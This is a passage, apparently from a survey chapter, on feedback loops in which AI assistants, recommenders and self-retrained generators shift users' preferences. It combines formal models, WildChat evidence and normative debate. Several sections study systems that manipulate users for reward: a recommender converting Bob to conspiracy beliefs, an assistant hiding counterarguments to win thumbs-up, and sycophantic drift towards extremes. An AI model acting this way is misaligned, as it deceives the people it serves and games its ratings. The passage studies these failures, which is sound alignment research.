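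The paper also simulates 1,000 user–assistant pairs with values in 60 dimensions and subjects them to sudden changes in circumstances. Recovery took longer when the assistant's influence $a$ was stronger, and much longer when $a$ was above about 0.25 and $b$ was below 0.1. In one run with $a = 0.5$, the population looked permanently stuck after a large shock, but the equations suggest it was only recovering slowly. With the other parameters at their defaults, closing half the remaining distance takes about 89 steps at $a = 0.5$, compared with 31 at $a = 0.1$ and 14 with no assistant, and the run lasted 150 steps. The paper's stability proof shows that every such displacement eventually fades.

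Users in this model have little reason to stop using a stale assistant, because how much they use it depends on how well it matches them, and it always trails them by only $v/b$. At the defaults, they use it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which user and assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

Several extensions make the drag worse. If the assistant also filters what the user learns about the world, so that half of what she takes for new circumstances is the assistant's picture of her, the lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18. If institutions also follow people's values, circumstances change more slowly. When institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, circumstances change at half their natural speed without assistants and at a third with them.

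In another extension, the assistant is influenced by a fixed set of values chosen by its developer as well as by the user's values. Suppose two communities never talk to each other, and their circumstances favour +1 and −1. If the developer's values are at 0 and pull on the assistant as strongly as the user does, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The developer's pull doesn't fade as the assistant gets to know its users, because the assistant's aim is no longer only to match them.

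The paper scores people by how close their values are to $E$, so a longer lag counts as a loss by definition. The authors concede that some shifts in norms are harmful and that an assistant anchored to older values could protect people from them. The model supports the claim that such an assistant slows change, but not the claim that slowing it wrongs anyone.

### Aiming slightly past the user

So far we have assumed that the assistant aims exactly at its user's opinion. Training on user feedback needn't produce this, since the reward formula showed that it can turn a 60% preference into something the assistant does 98% of the time. To model this exaggeration, we measure opinions from the centre of the scale, so that 0.6 becomes 0.1, and have the assistant aim at $(1+\kappa)\,x$, slightly further from the centre than the user's opinion $x$.

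With any $\kappa$ above 0, the loop's only resting point is the centre, and opinions keep moving away from it. At $a = b = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the user's distance from the centre doubles about every 142 rounds. Raising $b$ to 0.5 shortens this to about 85 rounds. An assistant that learns faster is therefore more dangerous here, although it was safer when it aimed at the user.

Real people don't seem to run away like this, and one reason may be that they never quite let go of where they began. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen built this into a well-known model of 1990, in which everyone keeps some attachment to their first opinion. Add it here as a pull $s$ back to $x_0$:

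$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,(m_t - x_t) + s\,(x_0 - x_t).$$

At rest the assistant stands at $(1+\kappa)x$, so its outward pull is $a\kappa x$, and it must balance the inward pull $s(x - x_0)$. That gives

$$x_\infty = \frac{s\,x_0}{s - a\kappa}, \qquad \text{provided } \kappa < \frac{s}{a}.$$

Here is what that means for someone who started at 0.55 on the usual scale, with $a = 0.1$ and $s = 0.02$.

| Overshoot κ | Distance from the centre grows by a factor of | Final opinion |
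|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 0.18 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 or more | no limit | end of the scale |

In the top row, where the assistant aims exactly at the user, even a weakly anchored user eventually returns all the way to her anchor, wherever the assistant started. In the lower rows, the drift is mild over most of the range but grows very rapidly near the threshold, so a developer who had measured a small effect at one level of overshoot couldn't safely extrapolate to a slightly higher one.

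The learning speed $b$ does not affect the final position, but it does affect how long the approach takes. At $\kappa = 0.1$ and $b = 0.1$, covering half the remaining distance takes about 150 rounds, so a short experiment would capture only the beginning of the approach.

The same algebra shows that the stability proof of Tomašev and colleagues depends on their assistant never overshooting. Under that assumption, the loop is stable for any positive settings. If the assistant could overshoot, the pull of circumstances $w$ would take the place of the anchor $s$, and the loop would be stable only while $\kappa$ stayed below $w/a$, which is 0.5 at their default settings.

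### A reader and a recommender that counts clicks

In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019) analysed a recommender that overshoots the reader's opinion as far as the scale allows. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and every article takes a position of either −1 or +1. A reader with opinion $x$ clicks on a +1 article with probability $(1+x)/2$ and on a −1 article with probability $(1-x)/2$. The recommender usually shows the side with the higher click rate so far. It shows the other side with a small probability $q$, in case the reader's tastes have changed.

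The reader follows the anchored equation above, with the latest article in place of the assistant's position. In the long run she settles near

$$x_\infty = \frac{s\,x_0 \pm a\,(1-2q)}{s+a},$$

with a plus if the feed has settled on +1 articles and a minus if it has settled on −1. Take a reader who starts at 0.3, with $s = a = 0.15$ and $q = 0.05$.

| Feed | Settles near | Share of articles clicked |
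|---|---|---|
| No feed | 0.30 | – |
| Random articles | 0.15 | 50% |
| Mostly +1 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Mostly −1 | −0.30 | 64% |

In the last row, a few unlucky early clicks can make the recommender wrongly favour the other side's articles, which then shift the reader's opinion until she does prefer that side. With these settings, this can happen to anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9. For a reader who holds on to her first opinion twice as strongly as she follows articles ($s = 0.2$, $a = 0.1$), it can happen only if she starts between −0.45 and 0.45.

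Rossi and colleagues measure distortion against the random feed, which gives 0.45 in either direction. Measuring induced drift, as defined at the start, requires a comparison with no feed at all, which gives 0.30 in one direction and 0.60 in the other. The results differ because a random mix of extreme articles also pulls this reader towards the centre.

Showing more random articles would reduce the distortion, but it would reduce the gain in clicks by a larger proportion. For a neutral reader, the gain over a random feed grows with the square of the distortion. With $s = a$, raising $q$ from 0.05 to 0.275 halves the distortion but removes three-quarters of the gain, lowering the click rate from 70% to 55%.

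The reader's preference for her own side affects only what she clicks. Every headline changes her opinion by the same rule, whether or not she clicks it, so all the bias in her opinion comes through the recommender. This makes the mechanism easy to see, although a feed with only the two extremes is not typical.

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated many users who could like, dislike or ignore items from across the whole opinion scale. How long they watched an item determined how much it shifted their opinions. Populations that started neutral polarised more readily than those that started divided, which fits the single-reader case, since chance affects people near the centre most. When items covered only a few positions, including neutral content reduced polarisation. So did promoting items that were popular with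 everyone, probably because a viral item acts partly as a shared source.

### When each model learns from the last one's hits

A generative model trained on its own popular outputs also changes the available options, which a recommender does not. The penalty in the reward formula kept training close to a fixed starting model, but here each new model becomes the starting point for the next round, so a small preference can grow over successive rounds.

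Suppose a model produces pictures of aeroplanes and cats in equal numbers. Users see two pictures at a time and, when there is one of each, pick the aeroplane 60% of the time. The developer retrains the model only on the pictures users pick. If $p$ is the share of aeroplanes before a round of retraining, the share afterwards is $p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$. The share rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, and passes 95% in the fourteenth round, although users' tastes haven't changed.

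Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let taste change too. After each round, users' preferences move some way towards the average of what the model now produces. With fixed preferences, the item people like best wins from any starting mix that includes it. With moving preferences, any item can win. The paper proves that each one has its own resting state, in which the model produces nothing else and users want nothing else, and that an item with a large enough head start in both output and preference ends up there. (Two items that users can't tell apart are an exception, since selection can't separate them.)

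The paper proves that adding enough *reference data*, meaning training data from outside the loop, leaves only one resting state, which the system reaches from any start. For two items, with reference data split evenly between them, the amount needed can be calculated exactly from the paper's equations. Let $\tau$ measure how sharply people choose. At $\tau = 5$, someone wholly in favour of one item picks it over the other 99% of the time.

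| Share of reference data | Possible final mixes |
|---|---|
| None | 100/0 or 0/100 |
| 10% | 95/5 or 5/95 |
| 50% | 64/36 or 36/64 |
| Above 56% | 50/50 only |

The threshold is $\tau/(4+\tau)$, so it falls to 20% with milder choosers ($\tau = 1$). Below the threshold, reference data makes the outcome less extreme, but chance early on still determines the winner.

The general proof has a much stricter condition, which at $\tau = 5$ allows only about one training example in ten billion to come from users' picks. Because the proof has to cover every possible case, it shows that a safe amount exists but is almost no help in estimating it.

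Wei and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures in ten categories, with a formula standing in for the users. When the simulated users began by preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they began by preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When reference data made up 90% of the training data, the categories stayed close to even whichever category the users first preferred. GPT-2, a small language model, behaved similarly but less smoothly when trained on news stories, and the share of sport exceeded 90% by round ten.

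These runs confirm that the model collapses onto what its users like, but they barely test whether users' preferences shift towards the model's output. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards that output per round, so in 20 rounds they could cover at most 18% of the distance. Most of the takeover came from repeated selection, as in the aeroplane example.

The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. When reference data made up half of the training data and was drawn evenly from all ten categories, four categories that the researchers wanted to protect each ended below 8%. When it made up only a third but was weighted towards those four, all four ended above 8%.

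### Counting the same evidence twice

Many opinions, unlike tastes, have a right answer. Feedback between an assistant and its users can lead such opinions astray because nobody keeps track of where a belief came from. The formal model of Qiu and colleagues has one assistant and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each of them takes a noisy measurement every round. Each user combines her own measurements with the assistant's stated belief and reports the result to the assistant, which combines everyone's reports.

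Both sides discount what they hear. The assistant accepts a fraction $\lambda_1$ of each user's stated certainty, and users accept a fraction $\lambda_2$ of the assistant's. Neither side discounts for the fact that it may be hearing its own evidence again. A measurement travels from a user to the assistant, comes back to all the users as if it were news, and sets off again in their next reports. Each round trip multiplies its total weight by

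$$R = (N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If $R$ is below 1, the echoes die away. At $R = 0.9$, each measurement counts ten times in total across all users, so people are overconfident but still reach the truth. If $R$ is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while fresh measurements arrive at a constant rate. The earliest evidence then outweighs everything that comes later, and the probability of settling on the truth is zero.

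The paper calls this a fairly weak condition, because with 100 users it is enough for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to be above 0.1. But that assumes the assistant gives each user the same weight however many users there are. If it instead treats the average of its 100 users as a single source, each user gets a weight of 0.01. Then $R$ equals $\lambda_2$, and beliefs lock in only if users trust the assistant more than themselves. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that people do scale down their trust as groups grow. For a personal assistant with one user, beliefs lock in only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself.

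"Zero probability of the truth" means that the final belief won't be exactly right, but it can still be close. With 100 users, equal trust on both sides and $R = 1.1$, the equations give a typical error of around 2% of the error in one person's measurement, because the early evidence still averages thousands of measurements. The final belief can be seriously wrong only if the early measurements share a bias, or if the truth changes later, when the population has become too certain to notice.

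Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum, and an authority that read and summarized all their statements. The people consulted the authority and updated their views for up to 200 rounds. Another model used statements from the forum to define the ends of the opinion scale. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the Supreme Court earlier, opinions began in two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5, and ended around 0.9.

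Convergence is expected when everyone listens to one source, but repeated averaging doesn't explain the move towards one end, because it would have left the group near 0.5. The summariser may have favoured the more popular view, which would act like a positive $\kappa$. But the same model played every part, so its own leanings could have caused the shift without any learning from the group.

### Signs of a loop in ChatGPT logs

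The formal model can't show whether any of this is happening, so the team looked for evidence in WildChat. This dataset contains about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a mirror site over a year. The team extracted 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and kept the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Their diversity score is high when two concepts picked at random from users' messages are usually on distant branches.

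If new versions learn from users and then narrow what users think about, diversity should start falling faster when a new version arrives. At all three version changes in the data, the trend for value-laden concepts turned downwards. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among those talking to GPT-3.5. For the last GPT-3.5 update, one measure also gave the opposite result.

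Changes in who was using the site could explain a change in the overall trend, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users. After each update, these users' diversity was lower on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. The p-value on the main measure was 0.07.

This is suggestive at best. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on newer human data, and any of them could change what people ask. Tasks may also have moved between the cheaper and the more expensive model. The authors say they aren't certain why the drops occur. The score also records only which subjects people raise, while the theory concerns what they think about them. Users could all ask about abortion and disagree about it, or ask about many different subjects and share the same opinions on all of them.

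### What drives each model apart or together

The models differ in what the learner aims at, and this accounts for most of the disagreement between their conclusions.

| Model | The learner aims at | What decides the outcome | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, constructed | Her current opinion | Relative speed, $a/b$ | They meet in between |
| One user, with overshoot | A point slightly beyond her | κ against $s/a$ | She settles further out, or runs away |
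| Tomašev and colleagues | Her past values | Relative speed, $a/b$ | She follows change more slowly |
| Rossi and colleagues | The side she clicks more | Her anchor, and early luck | Drift to one side |
| Wei and colleagues | Users' picks plus reference data | Share of reference data | One stable mix, or an early leader dominates |
| Qiu and colleagues | Users' stated beliefs | $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ | The truth, or a confident error |

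As in the previous section, people's opinions converge when they listen to the same source. Drift from the starting point keeps growing only if some step amplifies it. In the constructed loop, that step is overshoot. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, it is a recommender that turns a slight lead in clicks into a nearly one-sided feed. It is repeated selection in the model by Wei and colleagues, and double counting in the one by Qiu and colleagues. The model by Tomašev and colleagues has no such step, which is why it always settles.

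Something the learner can't rewrite, such as a first opinion, outside data or changing circumstances, counteracts the amplification. Its effect depends on how strong it is relative to the amplification. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, fresh evidence keeps arriving, but above the threshold it arrives too slowly to matter.

An anchor can also keep the learners apart. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies models that each train on their own fixed preference data while observing one another. The models generally go on disagreeing if each has to stay close to its own original version, but a single collective rule emerges if each has to stay close to an average of its neighbours instead. Because the preferences never change, the result covers only the assistants' learning.

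### Adding a confidence bound

None of these main results includes a confidence bound between the user and the learner. In the simple loop, adding one delays the user's drift and makes it smaller. If the user starts at 0.3, the assistant starts at 0.5, and she ignores it whenever it is more than 0.1 away, she doesn't move at first. But the assistant's position moves towards hers as it learns. With $b = 0.2$ it is within the bound after four rounds, and she ends at about 0.307, compared with 0.318 without the bound. With $b = 0.02$ it takes 35 rounds, and she ends at about 0.35 instead of 0.4. A bound can protect a user from a distant source that stays where it is, but it can't keep out one that moves close enough to fall within it.

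It does little to limit overshoot either, because an assistant that aims only slightly past its user's view stays within her confidence bound, as the leading assistant did.

With a confidence bound in Rossi and colleagues' model, a balanced feed moderates only readers who listen to articles from both sides, so the effect depends on where a reader starts. A bound of 0.24 on the usual scale is 0.48 on theirs. A reader who starts at 0.3 would ignore both kinds of article and stay there. A reader who starts at 0.6 would hear only articles from her own side, so even a random feed would move her to about 0.73, whereas without a bound it would bring her to 0.30.

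Wei and colleagues sketch a version in which users respond less to output unlike their current preferences. Their response never quite falls to zero, so this slows the change without blocking it, and the states in which one item has taken over still exist. They leave open what happens when several groups of users respond in different ways. Tomašev and colleagues put a bound between people, which allows separate clusters to survive, but they put none between a person and her assistant. A bound there would seldom matter, because the assistant is always close to her. A bound on how far circumstances can move before she ignores them would matter more, because after a large shock nothing would pull her towards the new values.

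With several groups, it also matters whether people who ignore the assistant still give it feedback. Suppose 60% of users are at 0.3, 40% are at 0.7, and all of them talk only to one shared assistant, which starts at 0.4. The bound is 0.15, $a$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.2. At first only the majority listens.

If everyone's feedback counts, the minority pulls the assistant's position up, and the majority follows the assistant. The minority doesn't move until roughly round 70, when the assistant comes close enough to influence it. Everyone ends at about 0.56, well above the original average of 0.46. If people who find the assistant too distant stop rating it, it learns only from the majority, and the majority stays near 0.31 and the minority at 0.7 permanently. This second case resembles the sorting of users between assistants that Törnberg and colleagues describe, except that the minority here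 has no other assistant to use.

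## Whether preference change caused by the learner is an alignment failure

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to act on people's preferences. By that standard, an assistant can succeed either by giving its users what they want or by changing what they want into something it already provides. Satisfied users leave the same ratings in both cases, so a developer who looks only at ratings can't tell which has happened.

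Changing preferences can make it unclear what an assistant should do, even when the assistant did not influence them. In the mildest version of Carroll and colleagues' story about Alice, she asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. She means both instructions, so the assistant cannot apply the rule "do what Alice prefers" until someone decides whether her earlier or later preference counts.

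### A reward for each version of the person

The usual mathematical model of training is a *Markov decision process*. The system observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The function $R$ never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers whatever affects how she judges the system's actions, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$:

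$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In this model, influence is any difference between how $\theta$ develops with the system and how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. This is the same as induced drift, except that it also covers changes in beliefs and moods.

Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He becomes or remains a believer if it shows him the theories, and returns to his ordinary self if it leaves him alone.

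| | Score for being left alone | Score for seeing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob would choose the same treatment for himself even if he were the other Bob. No policy is best for both, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*. The best policy then depends on whose scores the system adds up. Over three steps, starting with ordinary Bob, the totals are:

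| Whose scores count | Left alone throughout | Shown theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

In the middle row, Bob rates the first step −100 before he believes the theories, then rates each of the next two steps 100 as a believer. Leaving him alone would still score higher if there were only one or two steps. If the final Bob judges every step, showing him theories scores higher even with a single step.

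Making $\theta$ part of the state and using one reward function for the enlarged state doesn't avoid the choice, because someone still has to decide how that function scores a step on which Bob's two selves disagree. The natural way is to use his scores at the time, which gives the middle row. Recording ordinary Bob's dislike as stronger than −100 doesn't help either, because by the same reasoning the believer could raise his own scores.

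### Which version ordinary training serves

The timing of feedback determines which of these selves a system serves, and developers rarely make that choice on purpose. A recommender trained to maximise total clicks, or a chatbot trained to maximise total thumbs-ups across its replies, serves the user as she is at each step, because each click comes from her current self. If users rate a whole conversation when it ends, training serves the self that the conversation has produced. If developers learn a user's preferences first and then train against that fixed record in long simulated conversations, they serve her initial self.

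Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches are rough. Real reward models mix the judgments of many people in many states of mind. Standard RLHF can be interpreted as serving either the final self or the momentary one, depending on whether a step is defined as a single word or a whole reply.

The planning horizon is the number of steps of reward that training counts. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon. A short horizon can also leave too little time for the reward gained through influence to exceed the reward given up to exert it, as with Bob over two steps. But a short horizon also leaves out later harms. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the user's trust afterwards, so a system that counts only today's click will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

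Lengthening the horizon can also make changing the person the best policy. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a system that adds up a person's scores as she gives them, where she has two possible states and can't return to the first. If her changed self would give a higher average score than the system could ever earn without changing her, changing her is the best policy over a long enough horizon. The two-step nudge described earlier is a small example.

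It isn't always clear how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It optimised only the next choice, but the prediction already depended on the videos it would choose afterwards. Each retraining updates the predictions to match the recommender's latest behaviour, and the recommender then chooses the best video under the new predictions. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this leads to the same policy as planning the whole session, if the predictions are accurate enough. They add that changing conditions and extra filtering may weaken the effect in practice.

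### Eight objectives and where they fail

The paper compares eight possible objectives.

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Scores from the person's current self at each step | Rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Scores from her final self | Rewards any change she ends up approving of |
| Scores from her initial self | Can lock her in, or make her later self miserable |
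| Scores from the selves she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that path, and can still push her off it |
| Current scores, but only with policies that leave her development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The current self's score for the next step alone | Can favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Scores from one self chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
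| No self worse off than if the system did nothing, and no way left to help one without hurting another | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that serves a user's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them, but it may have reason to keep them from changing. If Bob is already a believer when the developer records his preferences, the best policy is to keep him a believer, and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Updating the record may not help, since Bob will ask to stay as he is if he is still a believer.

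This objective can also change the preferences it serves. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him to start writing. He then finds that he dislikes a poet's life and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

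A system that serves a person's current self at each step can act against the preferences of every version of her. Suppose a user gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being pushed. After a push she is easier to please, and gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being pushed. She prefers being left alone in both states, by the same margin. But a system that maximizes her total score will push her at every step except the last, because continued pushing gets 20 a step after the first push, while never pushing gets 5. The system would have the same incentive if a push only made her more generous with her ratings.

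Requiring agreement among all the selves rules this out. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score by the standards of $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This can permit useful influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the assistant could persuade Taylor of either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both would rather have the other career than remain stuck, so the assistant may encourage either one.

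Such agreement may be rare. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would usually recommend inaction, and Carroll and colleagues concede that it is very cautious. It isn't clear what inaction would be for a feed, since a feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

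### Why the numbers can't settle it

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise, which would energise her. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once energised she scores them at 100 and −100.

Many people would approve of nudging Diana off her couch but not of converting Bob. Any rule based only on the scores and how they change has to treat the two cases alike, so it must either allow both interventions or rule out both. The agreement rule rules out both. Some people would say that leaving Diana alone is right, because she is entitled not to be pestered. But anyone who thinks the cases differ has to appeal to something other than the scores, such as how the change came about or whether the new beliefs are true.

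### Holding the assistant to the preferences it started with

One position is that any shift the user didn't ask for is an alignment failure. She took on the assistant to help with the aims she already had, and approving of the change later doesn't mean she consented to it when it began. This rule is also easier to audit than a judgment about which changes were good for her, and under it a company can't excuse a shift by saying its users are happier now. Scale strengthens the argument, because a friend who changes her mind about rent caps affects one person, while a shared assistant could move millions of people in the same direction without any of them having agreed to it.

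The rule is too broad because it forbids changes that few people would call failures. If the woman asks about rent caps and learns that the proposed one wouldn't cover her building, her view may shift even though she never asked for that. The people whom GPT-4 Turbo made less sure of a conspiracy theory hadn't asked it to change their minds either.

The rule also has to separate induced drift from drift that would have happened anyway, because only induced drift can reasonably count against the assistant. In the earlier example, the news alone would have caused more than half of the woman's shift on rent caps. If the assistant had to prevent the whole shift, it would have to counteract the news, and doing so would itself influence her.

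Kanwal and Tran propose a milder rule, which limits influence without banning it. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline $\pi_0$, and set a budget $B$ for the total distance $d$ between them:

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B.$$

The baseline needn't be inaction. For a teaching assistant, it might be a human tutor.

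The formula compares averages, so it can miss the influence of a sycophantic assistant. Suppose the assistant moves an undecided user to 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on which way her first question happens to lean. Her expected opinion is 0.5, just as it would have been without the assistant, so the measured influence is zero even though she is certain to end up at an extreme. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the whole distribution of possible paths.

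### Judging how the preference changed

On one view, preference drift is a failure only if it came about in the wrong way. Most of us would judge a teacher and a con artist differently even if they left someone with the same new conviction. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately. AI systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. One test Ammann has suggested is how far the person determined the change herself.

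Franklin and colleagues point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. They collect several attempts to say which methods of changing preferences are unacceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to hidden influence because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want.

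In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which adjust to what is available without the person intending it. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own character. The distinction matters for an assistant trained on user satisfaction, because ratings rise if users stop wanting what it does badly. For example, people who stop expecting it to challenge them will no longer mark it down for failing to.

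The process can be wrong even if nobody planned it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) study such unintended manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Suppose the woman's assistant has stopped mentioning the case against rent caps because users gave those answers fewer thumbs-up clicks. She believes she has weighed both sides. If asked why she favours a cap, she would cite the evidence but not mention that it was selected, because she doesn't know. This influence fails Colburn's test even if every sentence she read was true and nobody at the company cares about rents. An assistant that changed her view just as much with a balanced account would pass.

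The test is hard to apply. Ashton and Franklin (2022) note in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* that when developers retrain a system repeatedly, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. An auditor also cannot judge the process one reply at a time. The truthful sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model never states a falsehood, and its bias shows only across many replies.

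An appeal to self-determination can also fail to settle which of a user's choices the assistant should follow. Alice told the assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. If she then asks for a burger and it refuses, it respects her earlier choice but overrides her later one, and both choices were her own.

### Asking the person afterwards

A third position is that the person herself should judge the change after it has happened, because she has then lived with the result, while her earlier self could only guess at it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some choices can't be made in the usual way, by comparing how much one would value each outcome. Someone deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what it will be like, and having one may change what she cares about. If Paul is right, the earlier self sometimes doesn't know enough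 to judge.

According to Carroll and colleagues' summary, Paul and Sunstein later proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterward. Kanwal and Tran include a similar condition, *reflective endorsement*, which depends on whether the person, looking back from her final preferences, would rather have taken another readily available path.

But the system may also have produced the approval. Bob approves after his conversion, and Alice approves after her assistant has soothed away her worries about her health. Final approval is the objective that gave Bob's conversion its highest score, 300. There are signs of the same problem in real use. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which Claude users seemed to have adopted a false belief got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

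Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's answer is to require approval both before and after the nudge. Their agreement rule extends this requirement from single nudges to whole policies. The rule protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, because she refuses when she is tired.

Another answer is to count only the approval a person would give with full information and enough time to think. Nobody can put users in that state, so developers would have to guess what they would approve of. Franklin and colleagues object more fundamentally that choosing this standard already depends on what people value in their own thinking. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection. An assistant that gradually changed a user's idea of good judgment would change the standard along with the preferences.

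Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) avoids giving any one self the last word. A person making a decision takes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. As a rough application, give ordinary Bob a weight of $w$ and the believer $1-w$, and let both score every step. Leaving Bob alone is then better if

$$10w - 100(1-w) > -100w + 100(1-w),$$

which means $w$ above about 0.65. Diana's trainer should nudge her if her tired self has less weight than that. A weighted average can therefore treat the two cases differently, and it never goes against a choice on which all the selves agree. But the weights now do all the work. Carroll and colleagues add that plans can become inconsistent if people reset the weights at each decision, and a learner that can influence preferences could presumably influence the weights as well.

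Approval means more if the person's beliefs are sound, so Kanwal and Tran add *epistemic integrity*, which requires that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not grow. This would rule out converting Bob, assuming the theories are false. It would also rule out pushing a user to one extreme or the other by chance, at least on questions of fact. One common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared distance between a person's stated probability and the truth (0 or 1). A user who is 50% sure has an error of 0.25. If the assistant makes her 90% sure of whichever answer she happened to mention first, she is right half the time, and her expected error rises to 0.41. Tastes and values have no such error to measure, so the problem of induced approval remains for them.

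### Aiming at norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the search for the version of a person whose preferences are the right ones. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that when preferences change, sometimes neither the old nor the new ones are better informed. If a woman takes up the piano and comes to love music she used to find dull, neither her old taste nor her new one is mistaken. They conclude that preferences can't be the final target of alignment, and that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant.

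Their sketch of those standards gives real guidance. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, or that her wishes in one situation carry over to another. It helps her understand the options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them develop in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people's interests.

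Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. Paid annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than report what they personally want, so their choices are evidence about a standard. This gives a further reason to worry about user feedback, since a user who clicks a heart at the end of a friendly chat is reporting how they felt without applying any standard. A company that replaces annotators' judgments with users' clicks moves from a rough measure of good assistance to a measure of what users like.

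Kanwal and Tran treat the formation of preferences as the target of alignment. They describe preferences as formed partly by interaction and layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. For example, patients favour a treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. Picking the better of two chatbot answers might therefore strengthen a preference as well as record it.

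They conclude that developers can't avoid influencing preferences and should govern how they do it. In addition to reflective endorsement, epistemic integrity and the limit on influence, they propose two constraints. A system shouldn't deepen conflict between the layers, for example by feeding a craving that undermines a commitment. And when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

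The main reply is that both proposals move the disagreement without resolving it. A good assistant is supposed to let values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but the dispute over process was about which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide this collectively. They add that majority judgments aren't enough, because if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system trained on their ratings will repeat it. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the layers, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow. Companies will decide these questions privately until there is a public answer.

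Still, this position has the practical advantage that people who disagree about which self has authority may agree that an assistant shouldn't hide counterarguments to earn a better rating. They can adopt that as a standard and check whether an assistant meets it without knowing anyone's true preferences.

### Keeping people as they are

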